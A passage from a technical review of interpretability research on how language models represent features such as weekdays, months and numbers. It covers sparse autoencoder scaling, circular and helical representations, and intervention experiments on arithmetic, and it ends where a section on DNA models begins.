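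In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. Each latent fired on its own arc, and the arcs were narrower in SAEs with more latents. Adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens on the circle.

Latents spent on a circle are not available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a budgeting problem. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains when it has $n_i$ latents, an ideal SAE with $N$ latents minimises

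$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

They assume that the frequency of feature $i$ falls off as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that its loss falls as $L_i \propto n_i^{-\beta}$ when $n_i$ latents represent it. When $\beta < \alpha$, extra latents keep reducing the loss on common manifolds. These manifolds take up so many latents that the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the total number of latents. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed a single latent, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

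Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. A circle alone poses little danger because extra latents stop helping much after a few dozen, but on higher-dimensional spheres the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. To estimate $\alpha$, they measured how quickly firing rates fall from common to rare latents in published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 model. They found slopes of 0.57 and 0.74, which they took to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. However, the slope in their formula is $1+\alpha$, so these measurements would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs outside the harmful range. The estimate is weak either way, because the firing rates of latents may differ from the frequencies of the underlying features.

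They give more weight to an experiment in which the points also varied in their distance from the centre, from 0.5 to 2. The SAEs stopped gaining from extra latents after about two per dimension. A likely reason is that a ReLU latent switches on when an activation reaches far enough in one direction. A threshold of 0.9 selects an arc of 26° on either side of that direction at radius 1, but 63° at radius 2 and nothing at radius 0.5, so a latent can't select the same narrow arc at every radius. The experiment covered only ReLU and the similar JumpReLU. A TopK encoder ranks latents against one another, and without bias terms the ranking doesn't depend on the radius, so TopK SAEs might still cover a shape of varying radius with many narrow latents.

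### Weekdays and months as circles

If an SAE spreads many latents around a circle, neighbouring latents point in similar directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used this to search for circles in language models:

1. Group latents whose directions have high cosine similarity.
2. Run the SAE on text and reconstruct each activation from the latents in one group only.
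3. Plot these partial reconstructions along their main directions of variation and look for shapes.

In GPT-2 small, they found the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for weekdays and months. They also scored each group automatically on whether its points could be split into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. It should not be possible to split a real two-dimensional feature in either way. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, so a researcher working down the list would soon have reached them. But the ranking depends on how the two scores are combined, and one circle fell to 105th under another rule.

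Engels and colleagues also fitted a circular probe inside the plane that the SAE found in Mistral's layer 8, and used it to change the day in the model's activations. At layer 8, this probe worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. When both probes were applied unchanged at layer 6, the SAE-based probe still shifted the model's answers, while the other had almost no effect.

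A general-purpose tool found cyclic structure without weekday labels, but it needed an added step and someone to recognise the circles. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable shapes, and they don't know whether few exist or the method missed them. A circle in the activations also may not mean that the model has one two-dimensional feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an alternative explanation from Prieto and colleagues, who produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

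### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, set out what it would mean for an SAE to represent a shape well. They model an activation as a sum of points, each on a different manifold. Every manifold has a dimension $k$, meaning the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it, which is 2 for a circle and 3 for a helix. An SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group $S$ of at most $k$ latents reconstructs every point $x$ on it to within a small error:

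$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can use many more latents than this: shattering, in which each latent covers its own patch, and dilution, in which redundant latents overlap.

| | Latents for the manifold | Which latents fire at a given point | Typical coupling between latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About $k$ | The whole group | Positive |
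| Shattering | Many more than $k$ | One or a few, and different ones elsewhere | Negative |
| Dilution | Many more than $k$ | Several redundant ones, overlapping with those at nearby points | Mixed |

The couplings in the last column come from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ when latent $i$ fires and $-1$ when it does not. The model gives each pattern of firing the probability

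$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together after controlling for the other latents, and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

The standard for capture is slightly too strict, because latents cannot be negative. Non-negative combinations of two directions cover only the wedge between them, so a circle centred on zero needs at least three latents. This matters little when an SAE uses far more latents than $k$, but it matters in a test that counts them exactly.

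### A test with 48 known shapes

In a real model, nobody knows which manifolds an SAE should find. Bhalla and colleagues therefore built artificial data from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each, rescaled them to the same typical size and placed each of the 48 at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such points, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents.

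With few active latents, the SAEs broke the shapes into fragments. With an intermediate number, compact groups of latents captured the shapes, and with many, redundant latents diluted them. Bhalla and colleagues report that the SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents, but that the groups were clearest in the couplings with 8 to 16. The higher range is easier to explain because the shapes have about 2.6 dimensions on average, so four shapes together need 10 or 11 directions.

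Researchers choose one number of active latents for the whole SAE, usually to balance accuracy against sparsity. In this test, that number also determined whether a circle appeared as one compact group or as scattered fragments. Researchers studying a real model can't tune the number against a known list of shapes, as they could with the 48 in this test.

### Five designs on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: the standard design, which penalises the total strength of the active latents, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which shares out active latents across a batch of activations) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). They trained the SAEs, which had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, on 500 million tokens and tested them on nine concepts, including colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years.

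For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues picked latents one at a time, choosing the one whose direction best explained what remained. They then measured how much of the shape the chosen latents reconstructed. On average, the reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents was well above the shape's own dimension, then levelled off. Principal component analysis described the same shapes well with only a few directions, so the SAEs' descriptions were less compact than they could have been. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. However, some of the extra latents may describe other things that varied in the prompts, such as the time of day in the weekday prompts.

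The full set of latents did preserve the shapes. When the researchers compared SAEs of different designs, the latents' directions matched only weakly, but the way the latents fired on one manifold was very similar across designs. The SAEs had divided up the same shape in different ways.

### Reading one latent at a time

Researchers usually label latents individually. Most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" would be correct, but it doesn't distinguish 1987 from 1997. Identifying the year takes at least two latents, and neither label indicates that the other latent is needed.

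This result also counts in favour of SAEs, because they learned a last-digit pattern without anyone specifying a base. Levy and Geva had to choose base 10 before circular probes could find decimal digits. But Bhalla and colleagues could see the SAE pattern because they plotted the latents against the year, which required knowing what to plot.

Reading single latents may lose less for weekdays. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's activation towards the previous or the next day, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3° around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far. Pushing an activation halfway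 towards the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Pushing it equally far along the difference between early and late times, in a direction off the circle, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

Uncertainty about the day did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near one of the two days but moved towards the centre of the circle. When the two days were equally likely, activations were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

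Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, an SAE would describe the activations well with one latent per day, whose strength reflects how strongly the text indicates that day. This would fit the SAE's assumption that each feature is one direction present to some degree, although the separate labels would leave out the order of the days. Gupta and colleagues warn that the result may not extend to quantities such as colour, because weekdays are already discrete. Temperatures and ages are harder to describe this way, because values between those represented by any two latents are also meaningful.

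### Can later grouping put the shape back together?

Defenders of SAEs can argue that none of this information is lost. Bhalla and colleagues agree that an SAE must preserve the geometry of activations if it reconstructs them accurately. Researchers can also regroup the latents afterwards, as the search by Engels and colleagues shows. Bhalla and colleagues regrouped latents too, and in the artificial test their method recovered the shapes even from SAEs that had not captured them.

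On Llama, they compared five ways of measuring whether two latents belong together. They took the top three latents for each of colours, weekdays and temperature, and checked whether each measure grouped the nine latents correctly. Two measures based on which latents fire together, the Ising couplings and a simpler conditional probability, separated the groups most clearly. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, separated them less clearly.

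The two studies are easier to reconcile on the circle. With 24 evenly spaced latents, neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so a chain of similar pairs links the whole circle. With 8 latents the similarity falls to 0.71, and with 4 it falls to zero, so the chain breaks. Grouping latents by direction can therefore succeed when an SAE covers a shape with many closely spaced latents but fail when it uses only a few. The comparison on nine latents is also a poor test of chaining, because the top three latents for a shape may come from distant parts of it.

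Grouping all of an SAE's features by their couplings, without labels, recovered temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a shape that nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of error and imprecision in scientific measurements, and unexpected discoveries like this justify using a general-purpose tool.

Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call later grouping unreliable, "a workaround, not a solution", mainly because many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes it harder to tell which latents fire together. Captured and shattered shapes have couplings that are mostly positive or mostly negative, so their latents form clear groups. Diluted shapes, the kind they found in real SAEs, have a mixture of both and are the hardest to group. The paper names only three of the nine known concepts as recovered in the unlabelled search, so it gives no rate at which the method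 misses shapes. A researcher who finds no group for a quantity therefore cannot conclude that the model has no shape for it.

### Every design presupposes a geometry

Switching to another SAE design replaces one assumption about shape with another. According to Hindupur and colleagues, ReLU and JumpReLU assume flat boundaries between concepts, and TopK assumes equal dimensions. TopK latents also fire in pyramid-shaped regions that spread out from the origin, which suits concepts that differ in angle.

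Hindupur and colleagues tested the assumption of equal dimensions on artificial clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active latents exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other designs adjusted the number automatically. In a second test, ReLU and JumpReLU identified a cluster perfectly when a flat boundary could separate it from the others. When no flat boundary could, their best latents scored at most 0.5, where 1 means no errors.

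They then designed an SAE called SpaDE for clusters that differ in both respects. Each latent has a landmark $w_i$ in activation space, and its strength depends on the distance from the activation to that landmark:

$$z = \operatorname{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\, d(h)\big), \qquad d_i(h) = \lVert h - w_i \rVert^2$$

Sparsemax turns the distances into non-negative strengths that add up to 1, most of them exactly zero. SpaDE identified both clusters perfectly in the second test. On activations from the image model DINOv2, its latents were also the most specific to single classes, with perfect scores for four of the ten classes.

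SpaDE fits language models much less well. In Bhalla and colleagues' Llama experiments, it explained about 62% of the variance, compared with roughly 85% or more for the five main designs. They also prove that landmarks lying close to the data cannot isolate one manifold when several occur together. If an activation contains both a weekday and a month, each landmark has to represent a combination, such as a Tuesday in March. Covering every combination takes 84 landmarks, whereas an SAE that adds up separate contributions needs only 19 latents, one for each day and month. Hindupur and colleagues had tested only mutually exclusive concepts, and they present SpaDE as an example of designing for known geometry, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

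### Designs that learn planes and curved surfaces

Two designs from 2026 build groups of directions into training, so that researchers don't have to assemble them afterwards. Dalili and Mahdavi replace single latents with small blocks in a design called SASA. Block $g$ has an encoder $E_g$ and a decoder $D_g$, each with several directions, and the SAE keeps the set $T$ of blocks that respond most strongly:

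$$\hat{h} = \sum_{g \in T} D_g E_g h$$

SASA does not penalise the individual coordinates inside a block, so it does not encourage splitting a circle into arcs. A further penalty discourages blocks from using more dimensions than they need. When Dalili and Mahdavi selected for responses to the names of months in Mistral 7B, they found 77 latents in an ordinary SAE but only 8 SASA blocks. The dominant block contained the full ring of months in calendar order.

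They also compared SASA with three ordinary designs on GPT-2, using the same training data and total number of directions. One measure was absorption, the extent to which other latents represent a concept when its main latents fail to.

| Measure on GPT-2 | SASA | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance kept when reconstructions replace activations | 98.7% | 99.6% to 99.7% |
| Absorption across ten families, such as weekdays and colours | 23.9% | 46.4% to 55.2% |
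| Accuracy in telling members of a family apart | 86.2% | 68.9% at best |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 86.3% to 88.4% |

The accuracy in telling members apart is the most relevant result here, since it measures whether the unit for weekdays also shows which weekday it is. This test may favour SASA because Dalili and Mahdavi chose up to six ordinary latents for their ability to detect the whole family. That could have excluded a latent that fires only on Tuesdays, which is poor at detecting the family but very good at identifying Tuesday. SASA's results also depend on block size. With two directions per block instead of six, absorption rose to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE. One six-dimensional block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, so a block can still mix several concepts.

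A SASA block is flat. It identifies the plane that contains a circle but has no representation of the circle itself, so researchers still have to plot the coordinates to see the shape. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latents that respond to curved regions. Each latent is a weighted sum of squares:

$$z_i = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\, (v_{ij}^\top h)^2$$

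With equal weights, this sum is $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ at every point on a circle in the plane of two perpendicular directions. A single latent can therefore fire equally on all seven days of the week, and the two projections $v_{ij}^\top h$ identify the day. Other weights give ellipsoids and hyperboloids.

Dooms and colleagues trained these autoencoders on the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. In every layer they tested, latents that combine several squares reconstructed the activations better than latents with a single square, which suggests that many features have more than one dimension. About five dimensions were enough to describe most of the combined latents. In their interactive viewer, one latent places uses of the word "drug" among coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another responds to specific years.

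These latents are no more stable than those of ordinary SAEs. Individual latents agreed only 15% to 50% between versions trained with different sparsity settings, while the space they covered together agreed by more than 90% when the settings were similar. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether altering the latents changes the model's output. They also did not measure how reliably the method recovers known shapes, although they could do so with the 48 artificial shapes.

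## Intervention experiments: whether the model uses what a tool reads

A better decoder recovers more of what an activation contains, but if later layers don't use that information, it doesn't explain more faithfully how the model reaches its answer. Cacioli pushed activations along a number line and found that the layer where a pattern is clearest may not be the layer where it affects the answer.

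Researchers can test in two ways whether a model uses the information that a tool reads from its activations. They can replace an activation with a reconstruction built from the reading, which tests whether the reading captures enough for the model to behave as before. They can also delete the part of the activation that the tool reads, which tests whether the model needs it. Both tests give stronger evidence than a probing score, but an intervention can mislead if it gives the model information it did not have.

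### Comparing numbers in different notations

Yuchi and colleagues found that a probe could identify the larger of two numbers much more accurately than the models' own answers did. One number was in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². In seven open models, the probe, a linear classifier applied at the end of the question, was over 90% accurate. The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

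| Accuracy (%) | Classifier | Model's answer | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the classifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average of all seven | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

The comparison is uneven, because the classifier learned from 8,000 labelled problems while each model saw one worked example. In that example the larger number came second, and Llama 2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama 2 always answered with the first. It was copying the answer's position in the example, so its score of 50.8% is weak evidence of whether it can compare numbers. Every model improved with more examples, and fine-tuning on the same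 8,000 problems closed most of the gap with the classifier. The models also compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation.

The classifier may also have computed part of the comparison itself, since a linear classifier can subtract one stored logarithm from another as easily as it can add two stored numbers. In four of the seven models, though, when the two numbers were close, the classifier did much better than a regression that predicted their ratio. Yuchi and colleagues infer that these four models probably compare the numbers internally.

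To test for a causal link, they fine-tuned the models again with the classifier's error added to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}}$$

Average accuracy rose by another 3.2 points, though Llama 3.1 did slightly worse. They conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. But the extra term also trains the model on which number is larger, so it could help even if the model never uses the classifier's direction. They acknowledge that they did not alter the representation while the model was answering, which would have tested this directly. One possible reason for a gap between what a classifier can read and what the model answers is Garcia's finding on counting, where the direction that held the count was nearly perpendicular to the output layer's rows for numbers.

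### Patching a helix into the model

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did run the direct test, on GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models added numbers from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation at the first number, $a$, as a combination of nine functions:

$$h_a \approx C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]_{T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100}$$

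The matrix $C$ comes from a linear regression. A helix combines a straight line with one circle, so this shape, which has four circles, is called a generalised helix. Periods 2, 5 and 10 were chosen because they stood out in the Fourier spectrum, and 100 partly because our number system is decimal.

For a problem such as 31 + 25, the researchers replaced the model's activation at 31 with the helix's version of 17 and measured how much the score of the token 42 rose. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of problems that the model solves correctly. For comparison, they patched in the real activation for 17, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. They also tried the same fits on five other tasks. The table compares the effects in GPT-J, with each fit at its best layer and the real activation's effect set to 100.

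| Effect (real activation = 100) | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 86 | 82 | 74 | 37 |
| $a - 23$ | 95 | 88 | 83 | 39 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 83 | 78 | 96 | 83 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 66 | 62 | 85 | 62 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 113 | 114 | 102 | 90 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 68 | 65 | 71 | 44 |

For addition, the helix reproduced 86% of the real activation's effect, compared with 74% for the principal components and 37% for the polynomial. The polynomial has as many terms as the helix, so flexibility alone does not explain the helix's success. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in a shuffled order, patching it in had no meaningful effect. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still outperformed the principal components on the other 20%. Deleting the helix's directions harmed addition about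 as much as deleting the whole activation. The helix therefore passes both kinds of test for addition, which probing could not have shown.

The helix's advantage over principal components is weaker evidence than it seems, because principal components are chosen for how much the activations vary along them, not for how the model uses them. A stronger test would compare the helix with nine directions trained to preserve the answer, with no assumption about waves. The helix also did worse than the principal components on three of the six tasks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number representations may contain structure the helix misses. A specialised reading of a number can therefore capture what the model uses in one task but miss part of what it uses in another.

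On the remainder task, both periodic fits raised the correct answer's score by more than the real activation did, perhaps because an artificial "even" signal is cleaner than a natural one. A larger effect on this measure therefore does not always mean a more accurate reconstruction.

### A clock or many partial rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as if turning the hand of a clock. To add 17 and 25 on the circle of period 10, the model starts with 17 at 252° and 25 at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, which is the same position as 72°, where numbers ending in 2 sit. The other circles supply the rest of the answer, 42.

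They traced this process through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token of the prompt. The small per-token networks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a + b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the answer. At some layers, patching in a nine-term helix for $a + b$ worked better than patching in 27 principal components. The missing piece is how the model combines the two helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses identities such as

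$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

but they could not isolate that calculation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for $a + b$ had a weaker effect, and they think that model probably uses a modified method.

Nikankin and colleagues (2025) offer a rival account. As Kantamneni and Tegmark summarise it, models do arithmetic with heuristics in specific neurons and follow no definite algorithm. For example, one neuron could raise the score of every answer ending in 2, and another the score of every answer between 38 and 47. Together they would raise the score of 42 the most, even though neither neuron performs addition.

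The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 1% of GPT-J's neurons, fixed the rest at their average values, and found that the model still solved 80% of the problems. The inputs to the important neurons rose and fell with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the neurons with the most direct effect typically raised and lowered the scores of answers in a repeating pattern. A neuron that raises the score of every tenth answer is a partial rule about the last digit. The accounts still differ on whether the model first builds a single representation of $a + b$ for such neurons to read. The patching results support such a representation in GPT-J and, less strongly, in Llama.

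GPT-J's wrong answers fit either account. Of these, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. A clock with the correct last digit but an error on the larger circle would produce such answers, and so would a set of rules in which the last-digit rule is the most reliable.

### Repairing four number embeddings

If a model relies on a regular code for numbers, correcting the embeddings that depart from it should improve the model's arithmetic. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* tested this on the four numbers that its sinusoidal probe misread in Llama 3 1B: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues froze the probe and adjusted the four embeddings by gradient descent to make the probe read them correctly. On problems with one of these numbers as an input or as the answer, the model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in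 addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplication.

Each number received one new embedding for all problems, so the repair could not have supplied the answer to a particular sum. The result is therefore better evidence that the model uses what the probe reads than its size suggests. Kadlčík and colleagues still call the scale anecdotal, because the probe left only four numbers to repair. The model's error rate on addition overall was 2.6%, so problems with these numbers remained unusually hard after the repair, although the two sets of problems may differ in other ways. Some models use one table for both input embeddings and the output layer. If this one does, the repair may have made the four numbers easier to output as well as to read.

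To test whether the waves matter, researchers could try a simpler repair, replacing the embedding of 4 with the average of the embeddings of 3 and 5. This would work well if the model only needed 4 to lie between its neighbours. But 3 and 5 are both odd, so on a wave of period 2 the average would mark 4 as odd too. If the model uses that wave, the average should do worse than the sinusoidal repair.

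### Steering towards the correct answer

Štefánik and colleagues intervened on results instead of inputs. They worked with three models and with multiplication and division problems that the models had got wrong:

1. Train a sinusoidal probe at each layer to predict the correct result.
2. For each integer $y$ from 0 to 999, start with a random vector and adjust it until the probe reads it as $y$. Call the result $e_y$.
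3. While the model works on a problem whose correct result is $y$, replace the activation $h$ with a blend, $\alpha h + (1-\alpha)\,e_y$.

Depending on the layer, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and up to 42% of the division errors. With so many possible answers, a push unrelated to the result would seldom produce the right one. The later layers must therefore treat $e_y$ as something like $y$, even though the researchers built it only to satisfy the probe. This is evidence that the probe reads a code the model can use.

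The researchers supplied the correct results, so the experiment does not show that the models had worked them out. Nobody could achieve the reported percentages in practice without already knowing the answer. The percentages also depend on the strength $\alpha$, for which Štefánik and colleagues report the best value for each layer, operation and probe. If they chose these values using the same problems on which they measured the results, the percentages are somewhat too favourable. Even under these conditions, most of the errors remained. The patch may leave out something that the later layers use, or the original activation may still bias the output towards the wrong answer.

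The experiment also provides little evidence about how specialised tools compare with general ones, because Štefánik and colleagues compared their parametric sinusoidal probe only with the older sinusoidal probe. The parametric probe did better in all but four settings. A general-purpose alternative would be to steer towards the average activation from problems with the same correct result, which requires no assumption about waves.

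In another experiment, Štefánik and colleagues used the probe only to decide where to intervene. Llama 3.2 3B solved 90.4% of multiplications but only 5.9% of divisions. A probe on at least one layer could still read the correct result in 26.3% of the multiplication errors and 94.4% of the division errors. These figures are inflated, because probing every layer gives many chances to be right. They then found the three layers after which a correct reading most often disappeared, separately for multiplication and division, and removed each one at a time.

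Accuracy improved in four of the six trials. Removing one layer raised multiplication accuracy to 92.9%, and all three removals reduced division errors, by 27% to 64%. If division accuracy started at 5.9%, the best removal raised it to about 66%. Such a large jump suggests that the model could already do many of the divisions but failed to output the results. This is a better test than steering because nobody supplied the answers. But the experiment didn't compare these removals with removing other layers, so we can't tell how much the probe contributed to the choice. Štefánik and colleagues also caution that the probes read very few correct results in the lower layers, which limits how widely the method applies.

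### General and supervised methods on the same sums

These studies use different models, problems and measures of success. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides common tests for many methods, including two tests of arithmetic.

The first test measures how well each method finds the connections that matter inside the model. Each method selects a set of connections, called a circuit, and the benchmark replaces the activity in the rest with activity from a different problem. It then measures how far the circuit's preference for the correct answer departs from the full model's, across circuits of many sizes. A score of zero is a perfect match. On addition and subtraction in Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits scored 0.75, while the best attribution methods scored 0.01 or less. These methods assume nothing about numbers, so a general-purpose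 tool can locate the connections used for arithmetic very well.

Identifying what that machinery represents was much harder. In the other test, Mueller and colleagues asked whether a method could find the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Adding 17 + 25 produces a carry because the units add up to 12, while 30 + 47 produces none. If a method has found the right part of the activation, copying that part from the second problem into the first should remove the carry and change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of these swaps that produce the expected answer, counting only problems that the model normally solves.

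Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of directions to make these swaps succeed. The other methods learn which existing units to swap, where the units are the raw entries of the activation, its principal components or the latents of a sparse autoencoder. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a follow-up competition, also lists the scores for swapping the whole activation. The table gives each method's best layer.

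| Successful carry swaps (%) | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 35 | 65 |
| Selected raw entries | 43 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 44 | 56 |
| Selected SAE latents | 44 | 55 |
| Whole activation | 35 | 45 |

DAS, the supervised method, did best on Llama, but on Gemma it did no better than swapping everything. SAE latents did about as well as raw entries on both models, so learning a dictionary brought no clear benefit. Even the SAE method used the carry labels to choose its latents, which makes the contrast between supervised and general methods less sharp.

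The benchmark also does not test specialisation for numbers. DAS assumes that the carry occupies a flat subspace, but it assumes nothing about digits or waves. Adding a helix or a sinusoidal code to this test would provide the comparison that the studies above lack.

Low scores may also reflect a wrong hypothesis rather than a weak tool. A model that adds by rotating circles needs no separate variable for the carry, and if it has none, even a perfect tool can't find one. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J sometimes forgets to carry, which should make answers that are 10 too low more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more. They found no significant difference. This suggests that forgotten carries do not explain the errors, but it does not show how the model handles carries when it answers correctly.

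One team in the competition extended DAS with more flexible, nonlinear functions and did clearly better on facts about cities. For a city's continent, the average score in Llama rose from 75% to 84%. On the carry, the team's submitted version only matched DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method may be expressive enough to find features that are not in the model.

### Why an intervention needs a stated assumption

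That warning rests on a theorem from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Methods such as DAS translate an activation $h$ into new coordinates $\phi(h)$, swap some of the coordinates between two runs, and translate the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. If the model's answer then changes as a proposed algorithm predicts, researchers take this as evidence that the model implements the algorithm. The theorem concerns what happens when $\phi$ can be any invertible function. In that case, every algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to every network that meets five conditions:

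- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The swaps must also use values that arise from real inputs, as they do in practice. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for language models, but note that the second or third fails in some settings. For example, the output layer of some models may make certain outputs impossible.

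The carry shows informally why the result holds. The network can use any method that adds correctly. Because each activation identifies its input, $\phi$ can recover the problem from the activation, compute the carry and store it in one coordinate, keeping everything else in the others. Changing the carry to 0 for 17 + 25 creates a combination that no ordinary input produces, so $\phi^{-1}$ can map it to any activation that makes the network output 32. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The swap therefore succeeds even if the network never carries, because $\phi$ computes the carry itself.

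The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues so also trained maps, using networks that can represent complicated invertible functions. One of their tasks was to complete a sentence about two people with the name of the person who receives something. They tried to match the models to an algorithm whose first step is to work out the order in which the names appear. In Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, the nonlinear maps reached near-perfect scores even when the models had random weights. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

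A linear map's score, by contrast, rose as the largest model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear map tracks what the model computes, but they say they cannot justify this formally.

Testing on new cases helps to show when a map, rather than the model, is doing the computation. The nonlinear map scored poorly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. A map that has memorised how to treat particular names has the same problem as a probe that has memorised labels, which control tasks were designed to detect. The equivalent test for numbers is to hold out some values, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with a fifth of theirs.

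Held-out tests do not remove the need for an assumption, because the maps did generalise to new sentences when the names were familiar. If $\phi$ may take any form, a successful intervention is compatible with every algorithm. It is evidence for a particular one only when researchers limit the map, which means assuming something about how the model encodes information. The helix is informative because its assumption is narrow. It allows nine functions of a number in their natural order, and it failed when the order was shuffled. It also needs no complicated map, since its circles lie in flat planes that a linear method could isolate.

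A simple map is not a complete safeguard either. In the experiment with names, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it too had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map when there is reason to expect a linear encoding. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity a better score justifies.

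## Evidence from models of DNA, proteins, time series and tables

Models of DNA, proteins, time series and tables are a useful test of whether specialised tools are needed, because researchers can often say exactly how these data differ from words. For example, each position in a DNA strand holds only one of four bases, and a time series has a fixed order. Much of the evidence concerns attribution methods, since biologists and doctors usually want to know which base or heartbeat led to a prediction.

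### DNA: slopes in directions no sequence can take

A DNA model usually receives each position in a sequence as four numbers, one for each of the bases A, C, G and T. The base that is present gets a 1 and the others get a 0, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). Every position in every real sequence therefore satisfies

$$x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T = 1$$

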